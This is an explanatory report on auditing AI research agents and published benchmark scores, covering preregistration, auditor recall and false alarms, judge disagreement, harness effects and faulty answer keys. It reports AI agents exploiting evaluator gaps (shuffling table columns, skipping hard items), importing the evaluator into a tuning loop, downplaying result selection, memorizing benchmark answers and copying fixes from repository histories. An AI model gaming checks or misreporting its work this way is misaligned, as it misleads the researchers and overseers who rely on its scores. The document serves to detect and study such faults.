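An evaluator checks only some of what a task requires, so a solution can raise its score by breaking a rule that the evaluator doesn't enforce. Suppose the classifier's evaluator divides the number of correct labels by the number of labels it receives. A classifier that labels 826 of 1,000 items correctly scores 82.6%. If it skips the 100 hardest items, and would have labeled 50 of them correctly, its score rises to 776 out of 900, or 86.2%. Rerunning the evaluator gives the same score, but an auditor who counts the labels will find that 100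 are missing.

Meng and colleagues also checked their 75 papers for such solutions, which they call specification violations. Five LLM judges read each solution alongside the evaluator and the task's rules, and a solution counted as a violation if at least three judges flagged it. Human reviewers then checked the flagged solutions.

| Agent | Papers with a violation |
|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 10 of 15 |
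| AI-Researcher | 1 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 0 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 15 |

AI-Researcher's violation occurred in a task about arranging a table so that a language model can reuse more of the text it has already processed. The score rises when neighbouring rows begin with the same text. The agent's solution moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but changed the table's meaning.

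DeepScientist used a similar trick. Its code ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then restored the original column names, which left values under the wrong headings. The evaluator counted rows and characters but did not check whether values were under the right headings. The solution's score of 0.697 passed the rerun. Only two of the five judges flagged the solution, so it did not count as a violation.

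One of ScientistOne's own submissions contained the same exploit, and only one judge noticed it. Meng and colleagues disclose both near-misses, but both agents still have a clean record in the table. ScientistOne also filters out solutions flagged for specification violations before it writes a paper, so a low count in a similar check is partly due to that filter.

A majority vote works poorly for faults that most judges miss. If each of five judges independently had a 40% chance of noticing an exploit, a majority would flag it about a third of the time, but at least one judge would flag it 92% of the time. One flag could therefore be enough to send the solution to a person, though this would cause more false alarms. For this exploit, a short program that only checks whether each column contains the same values as before, in any order, would be better than any number of judges.

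Three agents independently found the same gap, which Meng and colleagues take as evidence that the benchmark has a real weakness. Once an auditor finds a solution that exploits such a gap, it makes sense to check all the other solutions to the same task.

### Cheating, mistake or unclear rule?

Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's ten violations to a mismatch between the system and the benchmark. The agent's instructions were to test several parameter settings, and the test code it could see showed how to import the evaluator. In ten runs, the agent imported the evaluator and built its own tuning loop around it. The researchers advise leaving this system out of comparisons on this check.

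The skipped items in the classifier example could also have three explanations. The agent may have noticed the gap in the evaluator and used it, a bug may have dropped the items, or the task may never have said that the classifier must label everything. The score of 86.2% is misleading in all three cases, so an auditor can reject it without knowing which explanation is correct. The remedy depends on the explanation, because only a change to the task's wording would fix an unclear rule.

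Several kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations:

- **Direction.** Honest mistakes should sometimes lower the score, as happened with one of the scores that AI Scientist-v2 copied from ablations.
- **Stated reasons.** Agent Laboratory's logs gave faster training or prototyping as the reason for a synthetic dataset. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the transcripts show that the agents were aware of the selection that their reports played down.
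- **Response to a clear rule.** If the behaviour stops when the task explicitly forbids it, the original wording was probably part of the cause.

An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence on their own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite studies in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect the process that produced its answer. It is easier to judge whether the agent disclosed its tuning loop or its use of a subset of the data, and this disclosure lets readers discount the result whatever the agent's reasons were.

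It is also best to report the score with and without the disputed attempts, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an auditor can find without the logs

Most of the traces described here are outside the paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much this affects detection by asking a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect each of their four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half of which had the fault. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. A positive verdict means the model reported the fault.

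| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Recall, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped most with leakage, which is usually a fault in the code. Selection remained the hardest to detect, and the model missed a third of the cases even with the complete record.

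The false-positive rate fell only from 44% to 30%, which is still too high for screening ordinary papers. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the positive verdicts would be right.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the model always received both. The faults may have been unusually easy to find. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted examples by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. A real agent might leave less consistent evidence, or none.

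Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper written by a research system. Their results support this, although they tested only two systems, both on machine-learning tasks.

### Writing the plan before the results

Selection is much easier to detect when the agent has committed to a plan. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister studies by recording the hypothesis, outcome measure and analysis before they see any results, so that readers can later compare the paper with the plan. The timestamped plan file that Lee and colleagues asked for serves the same purpose.

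For the classifier, a useful plan would fix these points:

- The test set and the metric (accuracy on all 1,000 items)
- The number of seeds for the classifier and for the baseline
- The statistic to report (the mean)
- The rule for choosing among versions, using validation data only
- The conditions for stopping, repeating or discarding a run

The plan names the statistic, so a program could reject the 84.2 without interpreting the report's prose. The plan would also have required more than one run of the baseline.

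An agent can defeat the purpose of a plan by running the experiment first and writing the plan afterwards, which takes only minutes. The execution system should therefore store the plan where the agent can't change it, and log every run from the start of the project. The auditor can then check that no test scores existed when the agent submitted the plan.

Agents also have good reasons to depart from a plan, for example when a dataset turns out to contain duplicates. Forbidding changes would force them to continue with a faulty experiment. Recording each change, the reason for it, and the results available at the time is enough. If an agent discovers something promising, it can write a new plan and test the finding with new seeds and, where possible, new data.

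An agent can plan in advance to use an easy benchmark or an unsuitable metric and then follow that plan exactly. Someone who knows the field should therefore review the plan before the runs begin, when it is still easy to change.

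## How reliable are the auditors?

A program with fixed rules, a language model or a person can carry out most of the checks described so far. All three miss faults and raise false alarms, and measuring how often requires test material whose faults are already known. Dong ran three preregistered studies using such material, one each on reported results, data and scientific code. They tested CrossAudit, which combines fixed checks with an auditor model from a different company than the writer model. In all three studies, recall is the share of faulty items that the auditor flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flagged.

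### False values that agree with each other

The study of results used the same 74 faulty reports as the re-execution test, plus a clean version of each. In 49 of the faulty reports, the files were inconsistent, for example because a sign had flipped or a value came from a different test case. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same false value, which was either 1,000 times too large or 5% off. The model auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each report four times, and a report counted as flagged if the auditor raised a serious objection in any reading.

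CrossAudit's fixed check flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the clean ones, but it missed the other 25 flawed reports. It tests whether each number agrees with the passage cited for it. It can't detect an error that every file repeats, because it doesn't test what the program would actually output.

The model flagged 23 of those 25. It had the program and its inputs, and it usually worked out the answer itself. In one case it calculated that the KL divergence between two small distributions (a measure of how much they differ) was 1, where the report gave 1,000. Its objection was sound in 21 of the 23 cases. In the other two, the model miscalculated and flagged a faulty report by luck. The study can't show how the model would have done on the 49 inconsistent reports without help, because its prompt included the fixed check's findings.

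The model also flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be clean, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%. Dong read the flags one by one and found that eight correctly identified defects in the test material. Most of those eight concerned a sentence saying that the program had run on the inputs in a certain file, when the inputs were written into the program call. The other four flags were mistakes, three because the model got the arithmetic wrong and one because it reported a syntax error that didn't exist.

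These reports suited the model because each result was a single number or a short list that it could compute by hand. In the classifier example, it could probably average the five saved accuracies and notice that the mean isn't 84.2. But it could not detect five invented log lines that average 84.2, because the only way to find the true accuracies is to train the classifier again.

### Faults in the data

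For the data study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows from four public tables, on subjects such as concrete strength and power plant output. Each sample came with a card that explained the columns and their units. Half the samples were clean, and each of the rest had one of seven faults, with 20 samples per fault. The fixed check was a validator, a program that applies rules taken from the cards.

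The validator flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and the model flagged 65. Each caught some that the other missed, and together they flagged 112. The table lists these figures beside those from the study of results.

| Items | Flagged by the fixed check | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 49 reports that disagree with their own files | 49 | Not tested separately |
| 25 reports with the same false value in every file | 0 | 23 |
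| 74 clean reports | 0 | 12, of which 8 had real defects |
| 140 faulty data samples | 92 | 65 |
| 140 clean data samples | 0 | 4 |

Eighty of the validator's 92 catches were faults that its rules covered directly: negative values where none are possible, duplicated rows, placeholder values of −999, and columns rounded to whole numbers. It missed 28 of the 40 samples with swapped columns or columns that mixed two units, because it could catch these only when a value happened to break some other rule. The model correctly explained the fault in 18 of those 28. In one sample, a mean radius was listed as 1.6 because that cell was in ångströms, and the model pointed out that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have a mean that low.

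The model was weak at finding faults that only show when many rows are compared. It flagged none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows, which a program can find instantly. Neither auditor caught any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled the target column (the quantity to be predicted) among 30% of the rows. Every value in such a column is plausible on its own, so an auditor would have to test how the target relates to the other columns. No rule on the cards required that test, and a model can't do it just by reading the rows.

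### When correct code looks wrong

The third study used SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems into steps and includes tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the programs. The auditor read 81 programs that failed their tests and 150 that passed, eight times each, without seeing the tests.

At first the auditor's instructions described the whole research problem, although each program implemented only one step of it. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the task description to focus on the step and left the programs unchanged. With the new description, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

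That is still a lot of false alarms. If one program in ten were defective, only about 18% of the flagged programs would have a defect. A single reading with the better description would raise that to about 26%, because it flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since an independent review that Dong cites found SciCode tests that contradict the task description or reject correct solutions.

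### Reading the same code again

A language model may find different faults each time it reads the same code, so asking it again may catch more of them. Dong measured the benefit on 110 short Python functions that passed the tests their author could see but failed a hidden set. These are hard cases because the visible tests had already removed the easy ones.

One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If every defect had the same 10.7% chance of discovery in each reading, eight independent readings would find

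1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 60%

The actual figure is half that because the auditors kept finding the same defects and missing the same others. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points.

Repeated reading also accumulates false alarms. On 150 correct functions, the rate rose to 16.0% after eight readings, from what Dong's figures imply was about 4.5% after one. Other ways to raise recall had the same cost:

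| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | About 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three models, twenty readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

The added instruction, a single sentence, told the auditor to find what the visible tests do not cover. It raised recall more than twelve extra readings by two other models did, at about the same false-positive rate. Anyone choosing an auditor by its recall therefore also needs to know its false-positive rate and the instructions it was given.

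An auditor can also flag a function without understanding its fault. In the one reading whose full text Dong kept, the auditor objected to nine of the 110 defective functions but described the actual failure in only five to seven of those nine, depending on how the two raters' verdicts are combined.

Some misses may not be the auditor's fault. All three models missed 57 of the defective functions in every reading, and the raters judged that for 44 of these the task description didn't specify what the hidden test required. But the same problem occurs in research when a plan specifies "accuracy" but not the items to measure it on.

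### Who checked these studies?

No person rated anything in Dong's studies. Claude designed, ran and wrote up the experiments as a research agent under Dong's direction, and was also one of the raters. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report, although it was one of the auditors being tested on general code. The work is a single-author preprint. The artifacts were small, one model wrote all the programs, and the faults in the reports and data were planted.

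Every report needed at least three rounds of review, and one needed 21. According to Dong, the model reviewer was reliable when it recomputed figures but not when it judged what they meant. One experiment showed the auditor the wrong program in 384 readings. The automated safeguards missed the error because they tested whether the code was identical across conditions, and every condition had the same wrong program. The agent discovered the mistake only when it noticed that a displayed program returned the exact answer the hidden tests had supposedly rejected.

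Tests with planted faults probably overstate how reliable auditors are, because errors that real authors made are harder to find. Dong cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which model reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

### Errors that real authors made

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases in which a paper describes one method and its code implements another. The cases come from complaints on GitHub and from papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. In one case, the code mapped two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, a step that the paper never mentions. The benchmark leaves out ordinary bugs and differences in settings that a user can change.

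Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and listed the mismatches it found between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the known mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of a larger set, but it had an advantage because it had planted those mismatches.

The models were best at detecting that the code lacked a step the paper described, and worst at detecting that the code did something the paper left out. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute the difference to the direction of the search. A reader can look for each of a paper's claims in the code, but a reader who starts from the code has to pick out the omissions that matter from hundreds of details that no paper would mention. If an agent adds a tuning loop without disclosing it, the error is of this harder-to-detect kind.

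Recall was also lower for long inputs, and for most models it was lowest for the most recent papers, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Both findings are a concern for auditing agents, because the papers they audit are always new and the directories can be very large.

Most of what the models reported was correct. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' extra findings by hand and added the valid ones to the known cases, for a total of 129 mismatches.

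| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are optimistic, because a mismatch that no person or model noticed isn't among the 129.

Models did much worse on SPOT, the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which uses errors that authors acknowledged or that led to a retraction. According to Dong's summary, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors or had a precision above 6.1%, and repeated runs rarely found the same errors.

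The low precision may understate how often the models are right, because an objection counts as correct only if it matches a listed error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* acknowledges that papers may contain unlisted errors and recommends that an expert look at whatever the models flag. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 Mini reported about 5.3 mismatches per paper, while the 72 papers had only 92 known mismatches in total. Scored against that list alone, roughly one in nine of its reports would count as correct. When people checked such reports from GPT-5, most were valid.

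Both benchmarks tested models that have since been overtaken, and SciCoQA's models could only read the code. A current agent that can run the code and search the logs may do better, since access to logs and code improved results in the study by Luo and colleagues. Neither benchmark has published results for such an agent, so 46.7% is what an early-2026 model achieved in one reading and may not be a limit.

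*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of agents' follow-up papers, found that paper and code disagreed in 52% of the relevant checks. If its judge also missed some mismatches, the true rate is higher.

### Two judges, two pass rates

GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions to that benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of them, with the same instructions, criteria and grading program. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The 12 included seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

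When grading the same submission more than once, the first judge gave the same verdict on 93% to 99% of the criteria, and the second on 98% to 100%. The two judges agreed with each other only 81% of the time on the integrity criteria. Running one judge four times, as *Into the Unknown* does, removes very little of the uncertainty, because every run applies that judge's standard.

The pass rate doubled with the second judge, although the share of criteria it failed per submission was only 5.4 percentage points lower. Small differences in strictness have a large effect on the pass rate because a submission has to meet every criterion. For example, raising the chance of passing each of 18 independent criteria from 95% to 98% would raise the chance of passing them all from 40% to 70%.

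The second judge may also have favoured agents from its own company. The table shows the share of integrity criteria that each judge failed.

| Agents from | First judge (OpenAI) | Second judge (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The second judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents if leniency is measured in percentage points (a drop of 8.6), and toward OpenAI's if it is measured as a proportion, since it failed only about a third as many of their criteria as the first judge did. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant by either measure, and the two judges also ran in different software. Nobody has reviewed the 438 verdicts on which the judges disagree, so it isn't known which judge an expert would agree with more often.

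### Should the auditor come from another company?

CrossAudit does not run when the writer and the auditor come from the same company, because the auditor may share the writer's blind spots or prefer text like its own. Dong's results on general code appear to support this rule strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as the model that wrote the functions, flagged four of the 110 defective ones in eight readings. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33.

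When only serious objections counted, Sonnet flagged very few functions, including just 3.3% of the correct ones. It often raised objections but graded them as minor. Counting all objections, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and GPT-5.6 Terra 34.5%, but Sonnet also had more false alarms. The first comparison therefore measures how readily each model calls a problem serious. Sonnet also ran at temperature zero and gave nearly the same verdict every time, so asking it again could add little.

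*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by new sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%.

The two models found partly different errors, but their misses were far from independent. The two reviews in the mixed pair separately found 37.3% and 42.7% of the errors, and together they would have found about 64% if their misses had been unrelated.

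The mixed pair may also have done better because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the artifacts where this comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, was no better than a new session of the original model. The original model scored best on programs but worse than every outside reviewer on tutorials.

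Song estimates that 9.4% of the false alarms raised by outside models acting as reviewers came from gaps in the models' knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer objected that some feature or tool did not exist. An auditor older than the agent it checks could easily reject a correct software version because it doesn't know that the version exists.

These percentages are also less reliable than they look. The artifacts were in Korean, and the scoring program looked partly for Korean keywords. In one run, 20 of the original model's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have scored them too low. Before publishing, Song audited the records and excluded one run of self-reviews. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so there was no way to confirm that they came from a model's review.

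In the experiment by Sion and April, a new session of the same model caught more faults than a model from another company, so the evidence for requiring a different company is weak. It seems more important to have a capable auditor in a new session and a fixed check for everything that a rule can express. If there is money for a second reading, it makes sense to use another company's best model, since in Song's study this never clearly did worse than a second reading by the same model and sometimes found much more.

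### What people add

The people who supplied the reference labels for several of these studies aren't perfectly consistent either. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the two annotators initially agreed on 41 of 48 numbers, then on 45 after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.89 between the two annotators, but 0.56 when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, scored 0.55 against the human labels. On this small sample, the model agreed with the human labels about as well as the first annotator agreed with their own earlier ones.

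Some evidence suggests that models already find more errors than people do. Dong cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs in model-written programs than people working unaided. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone. SciCoQA provides similar evidence. Its 92 known mismatches come to little more than one per paper, but the combined list for the 20 hand-checked papers has more than six per paper. This isn't a fair comparison, because the people who filed the original complaints were trying to use the code and had no reason to list every mismatch.

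People were needed to reject the bad candidates that a model proposed. While building SciCoQA, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had a small model search 10,636 GitHub issues for mismatches between papers and their code. The model proposed 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. When they later checked the models' findings, they used only papers from their own fields, because judging a mismatch takes a detailed understanding of both the paper and the code.

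That expertise makes human review expensive, but none of these studies timed the reviewers or reported what they cost. Jacoby gave the National Academies a figure of eight hours per article, but that was for rerunning computations, and it predates coding agents that can do much of that work.

Reviewers who read only what a program or model has flagged save time, but they miss any fault it failed to flag. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on the 20 papers included 53 real mismatches and only three false ones, so a reviewer reading them would waste little effort on false alarms but would never see the other 76 mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that a person can filter out a false alarm, while a missed fault gives false assurance without anyone noticing. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of unflagged items, the only part of their work that can show how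 much the other auditors miss.

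## How are published AI evaluation scores checked?

Code also produces the scores that developers publish for their AI models, so all the checks described so far apply to them. Most come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an evaluator that marks each answer. Benchmarks add two difficulties. People compare scores that different organisations measured differently, and a mistake in one answer key may affect hundreds of scores.

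### What a reader needs to recheck a score

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and its fix counts as correct if the repository's tests pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch runs this benchmark, including many details that could affect the score. The prompt tells the model not to modify the tests. The model works in a container without network access, and Epoch removes the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix. Sixteen of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on Epoch's computers, so its scores cover the other 484. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

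Leaving out 16 tasks could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch expects a far smaller effect because other runs have solved 11 of them. Changes to the harness (the software around the model during a test) had a larger effect. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and scores improved significantly. It gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and stopped showing the older results by default. Without the version number, readers could attribute gains from the harness upgrade to the model.

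| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | The provider has since changed the model behind the same name |
| Harness, with its tools and limits | A better harness looks like a better model |
| Full prompts | One tester gives an instruction that another leaves out |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | The model gets more or less time to think in the second test |
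| Number of attempts per task, and how they count | A model that solves a task half the time will pass at least one of four attempts 94% of the time |
| List of tasks used | Two scores cover different tasks |
| Evaluator code and software versions | A correct answer fails because a library has changed |
| Output and verdict for every task | Nobody can find marking errors or apply a different rule |

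An auditor who has a model's saved outputs can recompute its score under different reporting rules without running the model again. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the test harness crashes on 20 others. The score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the tester excludes them. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a study that re-graded saved outputs from several kinds of task and found that changing only the reporting rule changed the scores.

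Evaluation software can save these records automatically. Epoch uses Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, which logs the settings, the messages and the score for each task. Readers can see the full prompt in Epoch's online log viewer.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

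The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
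| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

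People can repeat a score without naming the harness that produced it. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the sentence that gives the 99.9% score doesn't name the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including the outlet itself, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggested a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 points with the Standard harness for both models.

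ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which makes its scores better for ranking models. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its own products use, and someone choosing a product will care more about those scores. But the Provider Adapter, which uses those settings, is harder to audit because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that it preserves. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels.

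### How large is the error bar?

Even with the same harness, a new test would give a somewhat different score, because the model might answer differently and other tasks of the same kind might be easier or harder. An error bar can cover either source of variation or both.

The classifier example shows how to calculate it. Its five accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.08 points, so the standard error of their mean is

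1.08 / √5 ≈ 0.48 points

This describes how much the mean would vary with other seeds on the same test set. The variation from the choice of items depends on the accuracy *p* and the number of items *n*:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.826 × 0.174 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The second figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that all five runs get the same items right. Combining the two gives √(0.48² + 1.2²), or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the report could state the accuracy as 82.6% ± 2.5 points.

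Running 100 seeds would reduce the standard error from seeds to 0.11 points, but no number of seeds would reduce the 1.2 points from the choice of items. Both errors matter for a claim about how well the method classifies such items in general, but only the error from seeds matters for a claim about these particular 1,000 items.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 64 scientific programming problems, mostly with one run each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50 problems (78.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59 (92.2%). By the same formula, their standard errors are 5.2 and 3.4 points. These errors already include the randomness of a single run, because it affects whether each problem counts as solved.

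The two models answered the same problems, so the error bar for the difference between them depends on which ones each solved. If *b* problems were solved only by the first model and *c* only by the second, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If Sol solved every problem that Opus did and nine more, the standard error of the 14.1-point gap would be 4.3 points, less than a third of the gap. If the two models never failed the same problem, the standard error would be 6.6 points, about half the gap. To tell which case is closer to the truth, a reader needs each model's result on each problem, not just the two total scores.

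GPT-5.5 solved 58 problems, one fewer than Sol. That difference is almost no evidence of which model is better, and Hu and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps.

### Independent tests and hidden tasks

ARC Prize and Epoch run the models themselves, so readers don't have to trust a developer's own test. The Center for AI Safety does the same for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark with 731 public tasks. According to the Center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model gets the same simple harness, which has only a command line. The Center runs the tests in Harbor, an open-source framework, and helped fix several faults in it that the first large runs exposed.

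Keeping evaluation tasks secret makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in training. But testing a hosted model requires sending the tasks to the company that runs it, so secrecy depends partly on that company.

Keeping a test's answers hidden also doesn't guarantee that the published method produced the score. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) describe a practice from image analysis in which researchers raise their score on a hidden test with undisclosed techniques, such as combining several models, then show the basic method on a public dataset, where anyone can reproduce it.

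### Mistakes in the answer key

Repeating a test can't expose an error in the answer key, because every run uses the same key. In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's second review, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they found.

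The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

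Some models could pass faulty tests because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorization. Each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A higher score on this benchmark could therefore result from memorizing more of the answers.

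OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents first investigated the tasks by running tests and inspecting files, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found more faults than the agents did. For example, they judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that covered too little, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

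The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks all rejected correct solutions, no model could score above 70% without cheating. Some of the faults must therefore let solutions pass, such as tests that cover too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch's harness for SWE-bench Verified removes that history.

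Scientific benchmarks need auditors who know the science. Hu and colleagues reviewed all 65 test problems in SciCode, the multi-step benchmark that Dong used to test auditors. One reviewer reworked each answer and looked for gaps in the problem description. In a second pass, they tried to refute every reported defect. They found 263 defects, of which 192 could cause the evaluator to reject a correct solution. Recognising 78% of those 192 required specialist knowledge.

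The most common scientific defect was a convention that the problem never stated. One problem asked for a matrix factorisation with two valid forms that differ only in a sign, but the answer key accepted just one. Other problems had wrong answers, required more precision than the method allows, or depended on the exact order of random numbers. Software versions also caused errors. When the researchers graded each solution in two software environments and accepted a pass in either, every model passed seven to nine more of the 287 steps.

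A model must get every step of a SciCode problem right to solve it, so a defect in one step affects the whole problem. The 192 defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. After the corrections, the share of problems that the 12 models solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth.

The corrected scores may be somewhat generous. The researchers made tests stricter for only eight defects and fixed many others by adding information to the problem. They argue that any well-posed problem needs this information, and they traced all 164 steps that four models newly solved to documented corrections. The tracing shows where the gains came from, but not whether each correction was the smallest possible. Other specialists can judge that from the published record of changes.

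| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed, out of 500 | 59.4% have serious faults |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Screening by agents, then five engineers per flagged task | About 30% broken |
| SciCode | All 65 test problems | 91% of the 64 that could be corrected may reject a correct solution |

Epoch's own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had similar flaws, and its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's reported score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier comes from the corrected version.

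An audit that starts with tasks that models fail, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, will mostly find tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, auditors also have to examine a sample of the solutions that passed.

### Checking logs when the code is secret

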